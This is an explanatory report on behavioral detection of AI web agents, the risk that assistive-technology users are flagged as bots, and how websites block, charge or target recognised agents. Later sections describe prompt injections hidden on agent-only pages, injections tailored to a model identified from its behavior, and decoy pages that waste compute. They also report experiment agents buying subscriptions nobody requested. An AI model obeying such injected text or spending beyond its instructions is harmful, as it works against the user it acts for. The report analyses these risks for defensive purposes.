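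The comparison between people and agents was not entirely fair, because the people were solving captchas, which in this collection involved only the mouse, while Claude was filling in forms, logging in and reading pages. When the researchers removed the typing and scrolling measurements, the results for agents stayed perfect. But people filling in a form may also move the mouse less than people solving a captcha. The researchers agree that a better test would give both groups the same tasks.

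They also tested 1,274 sessions at four levels of disguise, and the classifier caught every session. All four disguises still ran through Playwright. The researchers expect that agents that send input another way would need different detection methods.

In Xu and Li's experiment, agents paused longer between page requests, with a median gap of 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.6 for people and 0.4 for simple bots. Detectors that can already identify the harness gain little from measuring these pauses. The pauses would matter more if the harness stopped leaving such obvious signs, although Xu and Li consider request timing unreliable because it is easy to alter.

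### The same model in different harnesses

Comparing different harnesses on the same model separates the two effects more directly. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on GPT-5.4-mini, and the classifier trained on behavior told them apart in every run, which suggests that the model isn't the main source of the signal. AutoGen and Skyvern, for example, filled in an email address with almost no key presses.

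These agents differ in how they plan as well as in how they produce clicks. Before it starts, Skyvern lists the pages it will visit, while Browser Use decides step by step. The results therefore reflect all the software around the model, including how that software organizes the model's work.

Claude's pointer movement also differed between two tools. Claude for Chrome made the pointer jump from click to click in the seven-agent experiment, but Kang and colleagues recorded movement between clicks when they ran Claude with Anthropic's computer-use tool. The two teams worked at different times and probably used different versions of the model, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of the three agents on GPT-5.4-mini.

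Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied 14 models and found that a site can often identify which one is running an agent, with F1 scores of up to 0.96, as long as all of them use the same harness. They tested two harnesses, one that showed the models only screenshots and one that also gave them the page's text. A classifier trained on one harness fell almost to chance accuracy on the other, because it had learned how each model behaved in a particular harness.

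The high scores within a single harness show that the model also affects the recorded behavior. Models running on the same software differed enough in timing and choice of action that many could be told apart.

Xu and Li's bots support the same conclusion. Two of the six were ordinary scripts, with no language model, that posed as agents by using Browser Use or Playwright MCP, a tool that connects models to Playwright. If the harness were the only source of the signal, these scripts should have looked like real agents. Two of the four classifiers did label nearly 50 of the 360 bot test visits as agents, but the random forest separated every script from every agent, including the 144 visits by scripts that used an agent's harness.

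The harness is therefore usually enough to tell a machine from a person. To tell an agent from a script in the same harness, a site needs signs of the model's decisions, such as how many actions the visitor takes and how they are spaced.

### What training the model would add

A developer who wants an agent to look like a machine doesn't have to train the model for that. All the agents in these experiments already looked like machines because of defaults their programmers chose for other reasons. A more consistent pattern, such as the fixed keystroke delay discussed earlier, would need only a change to the harness.

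Training the model would also not guarantee a signature, because the harness determines how the model's decisions appear on the page. Suppose a developer trains a model to scroll down exactly three times before it clicks a button. In a screenshot harness, the page might log three scrolls of equal length. In a harness that lets the model click a button by its tag, the model may have no reason to scroll, or the software may add its own scroll to bring the button into view. A site that looked for exactly three scrolls would recognize the model in one product and miss it in another.

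The results from Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that habits models pick up by accident survive a change of harness poorly. A deliberately trained habit might survive better, especially if it affected a choice that every harness has to carry out, such as which of two equivalent links to follow. The behavioral watermarks discussed earlier use choices of this kind. None of these experiments tested whether a website could still read such a pattern in its own logs after the model moved to a new harness.

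A model that writes its own Playwright script has more control over timing, but whoever runs the agent can still restrict or rewrite the script.

The same limits apply to training a model to act like a person. A model might learn to compare several products, read the reviews and hesitate before buying. But if an ordinary automation library carries out its clicks, the mouse button will still stay down for the same few milliseconds every time. In the Munich experiment, that regularity and the small number of mousemove events were enough to identify the agent, whatever it clicked.

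### How long the signs will last

One unintended sign of an agent may already have disappeared. In the May experiment, Skyvern typed the end of a long text with real keystrokes, but Kang and colleagues later recorded no key presses when it filled in a field. Their text was shorter and the version may have been different, but a site that looked for Skyvern's typing rhythm would have had nothing to measure. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint also changed during the May experiment.

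None of the four experiments trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect accuracy to decline as agents change. Retraining would help, but someone would first have to notice the change and record new sessions.

FP-Agent also can't identify new agents, because it has only eight labels and must label an unfamiliar agent as one of the seven it knows or as human. The large gap between the students and all seven agents suggests that it would often still classify a new agent as a machine, though this is less likely if the agent's developers deliberately made it look human.

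Deliberate disguise already works against many current defenses. In a November 2026 stress test, an agent built to disguise itself got past most of the defenses tested, including 89 percent of the page-access checks in one benchmark (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*).

The high scores in the other experiments therefore mostly apply to agents that aren't trying to hide. A site can use behavior to count those agents, or to find the ones that don't sign their requests, but it can't assume that everyone else is human. If ordinary harnesses also start to produce more natural input, sites will have to let more agents through or treat smaller departures from typical human behavior as suspicious, even though many people depart from it too.

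## People who are mistaken for machines

Most of the signs that reveal an agent are gaps in the log. The log shows no pointer movement, text appears without keystrokes, or the page jumps straight to a button. Some people leave the same gaps because they can't see the pointer to use a mouse, or because unsteady hands make typing hard.

### Input without a mouse

Many disabled people use a computer through assistive technology such as screen readers, switches and dictation software. A screen reader speaks the contents of a page or sends them to a braille display, and its user moves from item to item with the keyboard. When the user presses Enter on a button, the browser sends the page a click event with no pointer movement before it. A switch user may have only one or two large buttons to press. Software highlights the options on the screen in turn, and the user presses the switch when the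 right one is highlighted.

| How the person works | What the page is likely to log | Agents with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard alone | Clicks with no pointer trail | Agents whose pointer jumps to its target |
| A screen reader's list of headings | A sudden jump down the page | Skyvern and Manus |
| Dictation | Whole words or phrases at once, often with no key events | Agents that use Playwright's fill() |
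| A password manager | A completed field with no keystrokes | Claude for Chrome |
| A switch | Few events, with long gaps between them | Agents waiting for their models |

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu et al., 2026) compared keyboard and mouse users. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people did the same 60 tasks, such as adding a frying pan to a cart on Walmart's website. The sighted group averaged 52 mouse actions and 21 key presses per task. The screen reader users averaged 179 key presses and no mouse actions. Nearly three quarters of their key presses were Tab or the arrow keys, which they used to move around. They also paused often to let the screen reader finish speaking.

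Those counts come from a recorder that ran on the computer itself. A web page would receive fewer keystrokes, because a screen reader intercepts many of them as commands, such as to read the next line or find the next heading.

A site that scrambled the accessibility tree to confuse the agents that read it would also make its pages unusable for blind visitors.

### Slow and unsteady hands

Motor impairments affect the telemetry that websites collect. In *Real-life ankle submovements and computer mouse use reflect patient-reported function*, people with ataxia, a loss of coordination, clicked on targets twice a week for four weeks. They were slower than people without ataxia, paused more often and for longer, and moved the pointer less smoothly and accurately. In *Evaluation of speed-accuracy trade-off in a computer task*, people with cerebral palsy also needed more time and had particular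 trouble with small targets.

Age also affects how well people control a cursor. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, younger adults kept the cursor on a moving disk 78 percent of the time, and older adults did much worse. The older group also used a mouse less in daily life.

An agent's pointer goes straight to the target, while the pointer of someone with a tremor shakes and wanders. A detector that has learned how agents behave should therefore rarely mistake that person for one, but a detector that flags anything unlike a typical person may well flag them. Long pauses could trigger either kind of detector, since they resemble the gaps of two to three seconds that Akamai associates with agents.

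### Who was in the samples

The near-perfect scores in the detection experiments are little evidence of how well detectors classify these visitors. The 546 human sessions in the largest experiment came from undergraduates at a single university, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover a limited range of tasks and computers. When a visitor doesn't use the pointer, Wang and colleagues' system records a placeholder value of −1 for each measurement of pointer movement. A classifier can interpret these placeholders correctly only if its training data includes enough people who produce them.

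The human data in the Munich experiment, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, are more worrying, because they came entirely from people solving captchas. A blind person can't solve a visual captcha, and someone who uses only a keyboard would not appear in a record of mouse movements. Of the artificial bots, 35 percent produced no mouse, scroll or keyboard events at all. All of the classifier's many examples of visitors that don't use a mouse were therefore machines.

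The classifier recognized even agents that replayed real human pointer movements, because their sessions still lacked the raw pointer and wheel events that a physical mouse produces. Sessions from people who use only a keyboard lack those events too.

Neither experiment shows that a detector would flag a blind visitor. A person's keystroke rhythm varies far more than an agent's, so a classifier trained on keyboard users might easily tell them from agents, but someone would first have to collect the training data.

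Some false positives have nothing to do with disability. The people Akamai's model misclassified as agents left after a single click. Someone who knows a site well and wants only the opening hours, or a screen reader user who has learned where the right link is, may also leave that quickly.

### A million sessions

The detector from the earlier example catches 99 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. On a site with a million sessions, 2 percent of them by agents, it would flag 19,800 agent sessions and 9,800 human ones, so about a third of the flagged sessions would be human.

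Now suppose that 5 percent of the people use some form of assistive input, and that the detector flags 10 percent of them. If the error rate for all people is still 1 percent, the flagged visitors break down like this:

| Visitors | Sessions | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20,000 | 99% | 19,800 |
| People with assistive input | 49,000 | 10% | 4,900 |
| All other people | 931,000 | About 0.5% | 4,900 |

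People who use assistive input make up 5% of human visitors but half of the people wrongly flagged as machines, so they are about 19 times as likely as other people to be flagged.

A small test could easily miss this. If 5 percent of the population uses assistive input, a random sample of 56 people would include about three such users. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of their sessions, there would be a 73 percent chance that it flagged none of the three. A researcher would need 29 of these users, with one session each, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one false positive.

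The average false positive rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. People don't change how they use a computer from one day to the next, so the same person may be flagged again and again, on every site that uses the detector. If false positives were random, everyone would run into a bot check about once in a hundred visits.

A site could ignore the absence of mouse events, but agents could then stop using the mouse too. Some models would have performed worse without it. In the test by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78 percent of the tasks with its normal controls and 42 percent with only a keyboard. Newer models would probably lose less. A better remedy is to train detectors on data from people who use assistive technology, because the site can then keep using other evidence, such as keystroke rhythm.

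### The test that follows

The usual advice is to give flagged visitors a way to prove they are human. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), which looks for contradictions in bots' browser fingerprints, recommends showing suspected bots a captcha instead of blocking them. A cookie could store the result, so people wouldn't have to solve a new one each time.

A captcha takes 32 seconds on average, according to a Cloudflare estimate cited in W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021). For most people that is a nuisance, but many disabled people can't solve one at all. A screen reader can't read a distorted image, the audio version distorts speech so heavily that people with good hearing struggle with it, and a deafblind person can use neither. Logic puzzles exclude some people with learning disabilities. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports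 that screen reader users ranked captchas as the most problematic thing on the web in a 2023–24 survey by the accessibility group WebAIM.

So the people most likely to fail the behavioral check may also be the least able to pass the captcha meant to correct its mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that agents, by contrast, can often solve captchas.

Google's reCAPTCHA has already mistaken people for machines. Version 2 has a checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot" and decides whether to show a puzzle based partly on mouse movements and keyboard navigation. It was once popular with disabled users because ticking the box was often enough. But W3C later noted widespread reports that people who navigated by keyboard got the visual puzzle. Some who asked for the audio version were refused with the message "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries."

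Those reports don't prove that keyboard use was the cause. W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly went well, and blocked cookies or private browsing could also trigger the puzzle. Site owners can do little about it because the checkbox runs in a frame that Google controls. In *Accessibility barriers in reCAPTCHA v2*, a post on Google's forum, a web developer using the name WebdevUTRGV (2026) complained that manual testing still found problems that only Google could fix.

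Version 3 of reCAPTCHA replaces the puzzle with a score that the site receives for each visitor, which is an improvement for disabled people who score high. Soper (2018), in *Recaptcha v3 Accessibility with screen readers*, worried that people who tab through a page would score low and then have no audio challenge to fall back on. Google lets each site decide how to respond to a low score, so a site can still show an inaccessible puzzle.

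A rival service, hCaptcha, offers blind people a cookie that exempts them from its visual puzzles. The National Federation of the Blind (2026), an American membership organization, condemned it in a resolution in July. To get the cookie, a blind person has to register an email address and complete further steps, such as sending codes by text message. Browser privacy settings often block the cookie, and when it expires the person has to start again. Many users report that the cookie fails without an error message.

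A more serious problem with registration is that it requires disabled people to identify themselves as disabled to get what others get without asking. W3C reports that disabled people and their organizations usually oppose such schemes strongly because of the stigma and loss of privacy.

The federation wants sites to use proof of work instead. The visitor's browser solves a small mathematical problem in the background, which takes very little computing for one person but a lot for someone running thousands of bots. This is a good defense against bulk abuse, although it may slow down old computers. A site could not use it to tell whether a visitor is an agent, because an agent's browser can solve the problem just as well. The anonymous tokens described earlier also spare people a puzzle, but they require a device or an earlier check that the issuer trusts.

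### Health in the log

Better data from disabled people would reduce false positives, but it would also make detectors better at recognizing disability. Browsers don't report to websites whether a visitor uses a screen reader, but a detector that learned to recognize screen reader users to avoid flagging them would infer it from their behavior.

The same records can reveal illness. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease*, researchers distinguished people in the early stages of Parkinson's from healthy people by how long they held down each key. The method requires no record of what the person typed or even which keys they pressed. Wang and colleagues use hold times, among other features, to recognize agents.

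Medical researchers have extensively studied how illness affects typing and mouse use. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* reviews 41 studies, including 25 on Parkinson's and ten on psychiatric disorders. About half of the Parkinson's studies recorded typing in everyday life rather than in a clinic. *Digital Remote Assessment of Motor and Speech Changes in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* extracts 32 features from a mouse-clicking task, including pauses and click duration, and compares each patient with norms from more than 200,000 healthy volunteers.

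A shop can't diagnose its customers from one purchase. Medical studies compare people who do the same task or type for a long time, and even their results don't always agree. *Differentiation of patients with mild cognitive impairment and healthy controls* found that the mouse movements of 22 patients were more irregular than those of 46 healthy people. *Can you detect early dementia from an email?* found that cognitively impaired older adults clicked more often, but found no difference in their mouse movements. A company that supplies bot protection to thousands of sites is more likely to be able to infer a person's health, because it may be able to observe the same person for years.

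European data protection law treats some of this data as sensitive. The General Data Protection Regulation counts behavioral characteristics as biometric data if they can identify a particular person. Data from a detector that only distinguishes people from machines may fall outside that definition, even though the same records could be used to identify people or infer an illness.

Much depends on whether anyone keeps the records. A script could compute a score in the visitor's browser, send only the score and delete the rest, but an agent's developer could then forge the score more easily. Disabled people seem to care whether records are kept. In *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) asked blind and low-vision users of AI image descriptions how they would want to read sensitive documents. Sixty percent preferred the AI tool to a human reader if it neither saved nor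 shared the images, but only 16 percent did if it sent them to a technology company.

### Agents as assistive technology

Disabled people also have more to gain from agents than most users do. The blind and low-vision participants in the experiment by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues completed 85 percent of the tasks, compared with 99 percent for sighted people, and took more than twice as long. They completed only 66 percent of the tasks that mostly involved several applications. An agent could take over the long search for the right button. It should also help someone with cerebral palsy, who could make one spoken request instead of dozens of difficult pointer movements.

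It is less clear how well this works in practice. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent for three weeks and recorded 1,258 commands in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. The agent, which used GPT-5, completed 52.5 percent of the commands and partly completed another third. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, and the study didn't cover websites.

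Some of the agent's errors were hard for a blind user to catch. In one case, it reported that Word had no option for custom margins, although Word has one. A sighted person can watch an agent work and notice when it goes wrong, but Kodandaram and colleagues had to build an interface so that participants could follow the agent with a screen reader.

Many participants wanted help with a task without handing over all of it. They asked for explanations of unfamiliar menus, or for help when they got stuck. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some kept the agent away from banking and passwords. *Morae* (2025), which presents a system that pauses an agent when its user has a choice to make, studied four blind or low-vision people who used an agent for everyday web tasks for a week. Both studies are far too small to show how many disabled people would come to depend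 on agents.

This kind of use makes visitors harder to sort, because a detector trained on sighted mouse users may classify both the person's keyboard navigation and the agent's clicks as automated.

Disability organizations are interested in AI but cautious about it. Silverman and colleagues' survey for the American Foundation for the Blind covered 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users. Of the disabled users who had AI describe images, 91 reported harm from its mistakes. One asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and got instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. The foundation recommends more accurate systems, stronger privacy and full accessibility.

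The National Federation of the Blind passed 16 resolutions at its 2026 convention, on subjects including captchas, hiring tests and AI coding tools, but none is devoted to whether websites may block agents. The issue may be too new, because blocking agents affects blind people only once they have agents that are useful to them.

### What a signature would change for disabled people

A machine signature affects disabled people differently depending on whether they use an agent. It would help a blind woman who shops with a screen reader and no agent only if nearly all agents carried one. Otherwise the shop would probably keep its behavioral detector, and her lack of pointer movement would still look suspicious.

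Human-like agents would make her situation worse. Suppose the agents in the million sessions got better at imitating people, and the site had to accept a false positive rate of 3 percent to keep catching 99 percent of them. It would then flag 29,400 people and 19,800 agents. The extra errors would probably fall most heavily on people whose input is already unusual.

Now suppose she shops through an agent. A signature makes the agent easy to recognize, and therefore easy to block. When apps blocked the assistant on ByteDance's phone, owners could still use those apps by hand, but someone who can't do that would lose access altogether. If shops turn away agents that don't pass as people, she has a much stronger reason than most customers to want one that does.

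A special signature for disabled people's agents would repeat the mistakes of the hCaptcha cookie. It would reveal to every site she visited that she is disabled, and someone would have to decide who qualified. Sites would also have to guard against scrapers using it. It would be better for her agent to identify itself only as an agent, like everyone else's, and for sites to admit agents that act for a customer. The signature would be harmless to her only as long as sites did so.

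### Disability law

Existing law is clearer about barriers to disabled people than about barriers to their software. In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible. The Justice Department postponed the deadlines by a year in April 2026 (National Federation of the Blind, *Justice Department Delays Web Accessibility Requirements; Federation Calls for Immediate Reversal*, 2026). In May, the Department of Health and Human Services also delayed its own rule for organizations it funds by a year. The National Federation of the Blind has sued over both delays (National Federation of the Blind, 2026).

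The government rule uses W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines as its technical standard. The guidelines require that people be able to use a page with a keyboard. They allow captchas if a text label explains what the captcha is for and there are versions for different senses. They don't require a site to admit AI agents, so a city could meet the standard and still block every agent, including one that a resident relies on.

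Private businesses come under a different part of the ADA, and American courts disagree about how far it applies to websites. That part requires a business to make reasonable changes to its policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless the change would fundamentally alter the service, so a shop that bans pets has to admit a guide dog. A disabled customer could argue that a shop that bans agents should likewise admit the one she needs. The shop could reply that its website already works with a screen reader, though this reply is weak if the site still takes her an hour to use. It could also reply that it can't distinguish her agent from a scraper, which is less convincing if her agent signs its requests.

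Hiring law gives a better idea of who is responsible for a faulty detector. Of the job seekers Silverman and colleagues surveyed, 42 percent had to take an automated test or interview. Disabled applicants reported more difficulties, including having to turn off their assistive technology. The National Federation of the Blind names five vendors whose tests often include timed tasks with a mouse, and notes that the ADA holds the employer responsible even when a vendor built the barrier. By the same reasoning, an employer that buys bot protection for its application form could be liable if the software locks out blind applicants.

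European law applies more broadly to private businesses. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many online shops to make their identification, security and payment functions accessible. A bot check at checkout plausibly counts as a security function. According to W3C, public procurement rules in the European Union and the United States also bar systems from relying on a single biometric identifier, because some people lack the characteristic it measures. Those rules were written with fingerprints and faces in mind, but a check based on how someone moves a mouse has the same flaw.

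## What websites do once they recognize an agent

People who argue for disguising agents, whether the agents serve blind shoppers or anyone else, assume that many sites will refuse the agents they recognize, or will overcharge or mislead the ones they let in. Some of this already happens on live sites, but some has appeared only in experiments.

| Response | On live sites | In experiments |
|---|---|---|
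| Blocking | Common | |
| Charging for access | Uncommon | |
| Different prices or offers | Apparently unmeasured | Some agents bought subscriptions nobody had asked for |
| Pages shown only to agents | Rare | Text that sites write for AI changes agents' answers |
| Hidden instructions | On tens of thousands of pages, mostly crude | A site could tailor them to the model |

### Blocking

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that runs in Meta's cloud and can manage email, book reservations and shop. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse out of its store. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a pop-up with the message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

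Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalized parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords", because Meta keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use but not read. Both companies could be right about the passwords, since Meta's systems can hold a password that the model never sees.

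Amazon recognized and blocked Meta's Muse assistant even though, by Amazon's account, Muse didn't identify itself. Identifying itself might not have helped either. Bishop's (2026) *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant entirely. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, although OpenAI already signs its agent's requests.

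By late November, Amazon and Meta were negotiating, mainly over search results and advertising, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", so Amazon seems to want commercial terms as well as identification. In the meantime, the block affects many users. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and Mark Zuckerberg says shopping is its most common use.

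Many other sites refuse agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from 4,705 popular sites with a program that identified itself as Chrome, then with the same program under other names. They fetched each page several times as Chrome to discount headlines and ads that change from visit to visit.

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
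| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for Claude's users) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (does the same for ChatGPT's users) | 21.2% |
| Googlebot (indexes pages for Google Search) | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot (collects training data) | 27.8% |

Sites refused the false Googlebot about as often as the false ChatGPT-User, which suggests that many were rejecting impostors and had no particular objection to AI. A second test by Chen and colleagues supports this. They had Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends requests from published addresses that sites can check, request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation of it. The real fetcher received 77 percent of the pages, and sites blocked it on only 2 percent. On another 14 percent, Anthropic's software declined to fetch the page, for example because the site had asked bots to stay away.

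Sites therefore treat an honest agent unfairly when it can't prove its identity. When the researchers' program went back to calling itself Chrome, 61 percent of the refusals disappeared. But these results favor proof of identity as the remedy, at least for reading public pages. Chen and colleagues didn't test logging in or buying, where sites have more at stake. Even for ordinary pages, 29 percent of online shops refused the AI fetchers, and 12 percent refused the unknown bot.

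Developers also can't easily find out in advance which sites will refuse their agents. A site can list the bots it doesn't want in a public file called robots.txt, but in 88 percent of the cases where a site refused an AI fetcher, the site's file didn't exclude that fetcher.

### Charging for access

A site can charge only the agents it recognizes. Chen and colleagues found that 3.9 percent of the refusals AI visitors met were requests for payment. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes prices that start at a tenth of a cent per page. Direct deals run up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest publishing groups. *Journalism Is Being Rebuilt for Buyers Without Browsers* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that USA Today Co. blocks about 99 percent of the AI bots that identify themselves while letting in approved partners.

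If sites charged a tenth of a cent per page, an agent that read 50 pages to choose a pair of socks would owe five cents. Most users would hardly notice that, and a publisher whose ads the agent ignores has a fair claim to the money. A charge would do more harm if it were high, or if sites offered terms only to a few large AI companies, because users of small agents would then lose access to those sites.

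### Different prices and offers

Nobody appears to have measured whether live shops quote agents different prices from those they quote people. Chen and colleagues skipped shopping carts and login pages, and their method can miss a changed price.

A shop that recognizes an agent might have reason to lower or raise its price. An agent can check twenty shops in the time a person checks two, so the shop might cut its price to win the sale. It might instead raise the price, because a customer who reads only the agent's summary may never see what other people pay.

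Experiments show that a site could exploit a careless agent. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian news site and had agents carry out tasks on it. One task was to look for a sweepstake and sign the user up. The prompt included made-up card details to use "if you need it" but didn't mention buying anything. When entry required a paid subscription, agents running GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought one in every trial, and those running Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70 percent.

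The agents also tended to take the first acceptable option. When the page had identical banner ads on both sides, each with a proper button, every agent that used a banner chose the left one. A shop that recognized such an agent could put its most profitable product first. These models are well out of date, and newer ones may be more careful with money. The experiment shows how a shop could use recognition to a user's disadvantage, but it is not evidence that shops do this.

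### Pages that only agents see

The clearest current example is the news magazine TIME, which on July 28, 2026, began placing ads on versions of its pages made for the roughly 70 AI agents it admits (*What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots*, The Media Copilot, 2026). The ads consist of facts about a brand and are labeled as sponsored. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026), a developer describes fetching the agent version of an ordinary article and getting a stripped-down copy with ads that human readers never see.

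Perplexity, which licenses TIME's journalism, called the ads deceptive. TIME labels them, but the label protects users only if the agent passes it on. An agent that reports a bank's sponsored claim as plain fact misleads its user, even though TIME labeled the claim. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, argues that the more important question is whether the agent is loyal to its user.

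Chen and colleagues also detected TIME's agent pages. They found only three other sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the ordinary page. Two served documentation for coding agents, and the third served an introduction for AI readers. About 5 percent of sites sent ChatGPT-User a page that differed in some way from the one they sent Chrome, but 3 percent did the same to the unknown bot. Most of the differences were shorter or different layouts for anything that wasn't a browser.

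Sites more often try to influence AI openly, in files anyone can read. Of 6,648 reachable domains, 17 percent publish a file called llms.txt, which is meant for language models. About 70 sites use it to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to trust over other sources, or which products to recommend. In a laboratory test of 66 of these instructions, models gave the answer the site's owner wanted about 7 percentage points more often when the instruction was present. Warning the models not to trust retrieved text didn't remove the effect. An agent disguised as a person would be just as exposed to these instructions if it opened one of the files.

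### Hidden instructions

A criminal could use recognition to hide a prompt injection. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that sends people a normal page and sends agents a copy with instructions to abandon the user's task, so a person who opened the page to check it would find nothing wrong.

Most injections on live sites don't depend on the site recognizing an agent. Chen and colleagues cite two scans that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for AI readers. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models tested ignored most of them. In their own sample, 77 sites sent AI visitors text that resembled an instruction to a model, and 76 of those sites sent browsers the same text. None of the four sites with agent-only text was trying to hijack an agent. These results are reassuring about popular sites, but a criminal would more likely use an obscure site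 or show the instructions only to an agent whose identity had been verified.

Disguising an agent as a human would protect it from attacks aimed only at recognized agents, but not from instructions that a site shows to every visitor, which are the more common kind of attack.

### Naming the model from its behavior

An attacker who knows that a visitor is an agent may also want to know which model runs it. In the study discussed earlier, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tested whether a site could identify the model. They gave 14 models four sets of tasks on live websites, two answering questions with Wikipedia and two shopping on Amazon. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks. The models saw only screenshots and acted through the same harness, and the researchers added a script that logged their clicks, scrolls and key presses.

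The researchers reduced each session to 41 measurements, such as the average gap between events and the spread of the click positions. They trained a classifier on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter. The F1 of 0.96 mentioned earlier was for the most recognizable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. The average F1 for all 14 models was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the tasks. Guessing would score about 0.07.

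Timing contributed most to these scores, especially how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays made a classifier trained on normal sessions do much worse. But it largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions, because it learned to use other evidence, such as where the model clicked. In a test with four models, giving them all the same step-by-step browsing instructions lowered F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, but training the classifier on sessions with those instructions raised it to 0.96.

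The classifier was much less reliable outside the conditions it had learned:

| Training and test sessions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same harness (six models) | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Trained on one harness, tested on the other (six models) | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Trained on both harnesses, tested on either (six models) | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Different tasks on the same website (14 models) | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Different website (14 models) | 0.26 to 0.30 |

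Guessing among six models would score about 0.17. An attacker can get around the change of harness by collecting examples from every common harness, preferably on the attacker's own site. This is affordable, since Lugoloobi and colleagues spent about three days and $2,890 in model fees on their data and could retrain the classifier in about three seconds.

A site also has to watch an agent for a while to identify its model. The classifier's average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Models missing from the training data were harder to detect. The classifier usually did better than chance on them, but it wasn't reliable.

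The study shows that a site could identify the model behind an agent, but it doesn't show that any site does. Although the tasks ran on real websites, neither Wikipedia nor Amazon identified the models. The study also left out human visitors and assumed that the site already knew it was dealing with an agent.

### Why the model's name helps an attacker

Models differ in which injections work on them. Suppose an attacker has an instruction tailored to each of the 14 models, and each instruction works half the time on the model it was written for and never on the others. Choosing an instruction at random would succeed in under 4 percent of visits, while using a classifier that identifies the model correctly three times out of four would raise that to about 38 percent.

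The attacker could put all 14 instructions on one page, but that would make them easier to notice. Showing only one instruction to one model also hides the attack from security researchers who check the page with a different model.

Lugoloobi and colleagues describe a second use, which is to waste the money of whoever runs the agent. Earlier research found that decoy problems on a web page can make a model reason at great length, which raises the cost of running it. A site that recognized an expensive model could send it through many redundant pages and leave other visitors alone. The site could also block one company's model while admitting competing models.

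### An agent, a model or a user

A developer who adds a signature has to decide how much it reveals.

| What the signature reveals | Legitimate use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor is an agent | Asking for confirmation, counting audiences | Blocking all agents |
| Which company's agent it is | Complaints, blocking a careless developer | Favoring some companies over others |
| Which model runs it | Very little on an ordinary visit | Tailored attacks |
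| Which user it acts for | Limits per customer, stopping an abusive account | Tracking, different prices for different people |

A shop that wants a second confirmation before a purchase only needs to know that the buyer is using an agent. If something goes wrong, it also needs to know whom to contact, and Web Bot Auth can identify the company behind the agent. The model's name is of almost no use to the shop, but it saves an attacker from having to work out which model the agent uses. A sensible default would be to reveal the company but not the model.

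The company's name narrows the list of possible models, and the agent's behavior may reveal which one it uses. A signature that identified the visitor only as an agent would reveal less, but websites would also have more trouble telling careless developers from careful ones.

An agent should reveal its user's identity only for a specific reason. A ticket seller may need a code that lets it enforce a limit per person, but a newspaper usually doesn't. Users who log in identify themselves to the site anyway, so leaving their identity out of the agent's signature protects people mainly on sites where they have no account.

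### What users and sites gain

The most immediate benefit to users would be a chance to stop a mistake. A publisher that recognized the agents in the sweepstake experiment could have asked the user, "Your agent wants to buy a subscription. Do you agree?" An agent's developer can build in the same question, but the site's version would still work if hidden text had hijacked the agent, as long as the site sent it to the user's phone or email rather than to the agent.

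Sites can also make their pages easier for agents to read. Nitu and colleagues found that agents working mainly from a page's code ignored picture ads until the ads had real buttons or text labels. Screen reader users need these improvements too, so pages built for agents could help blind visitors who don't use an agent.

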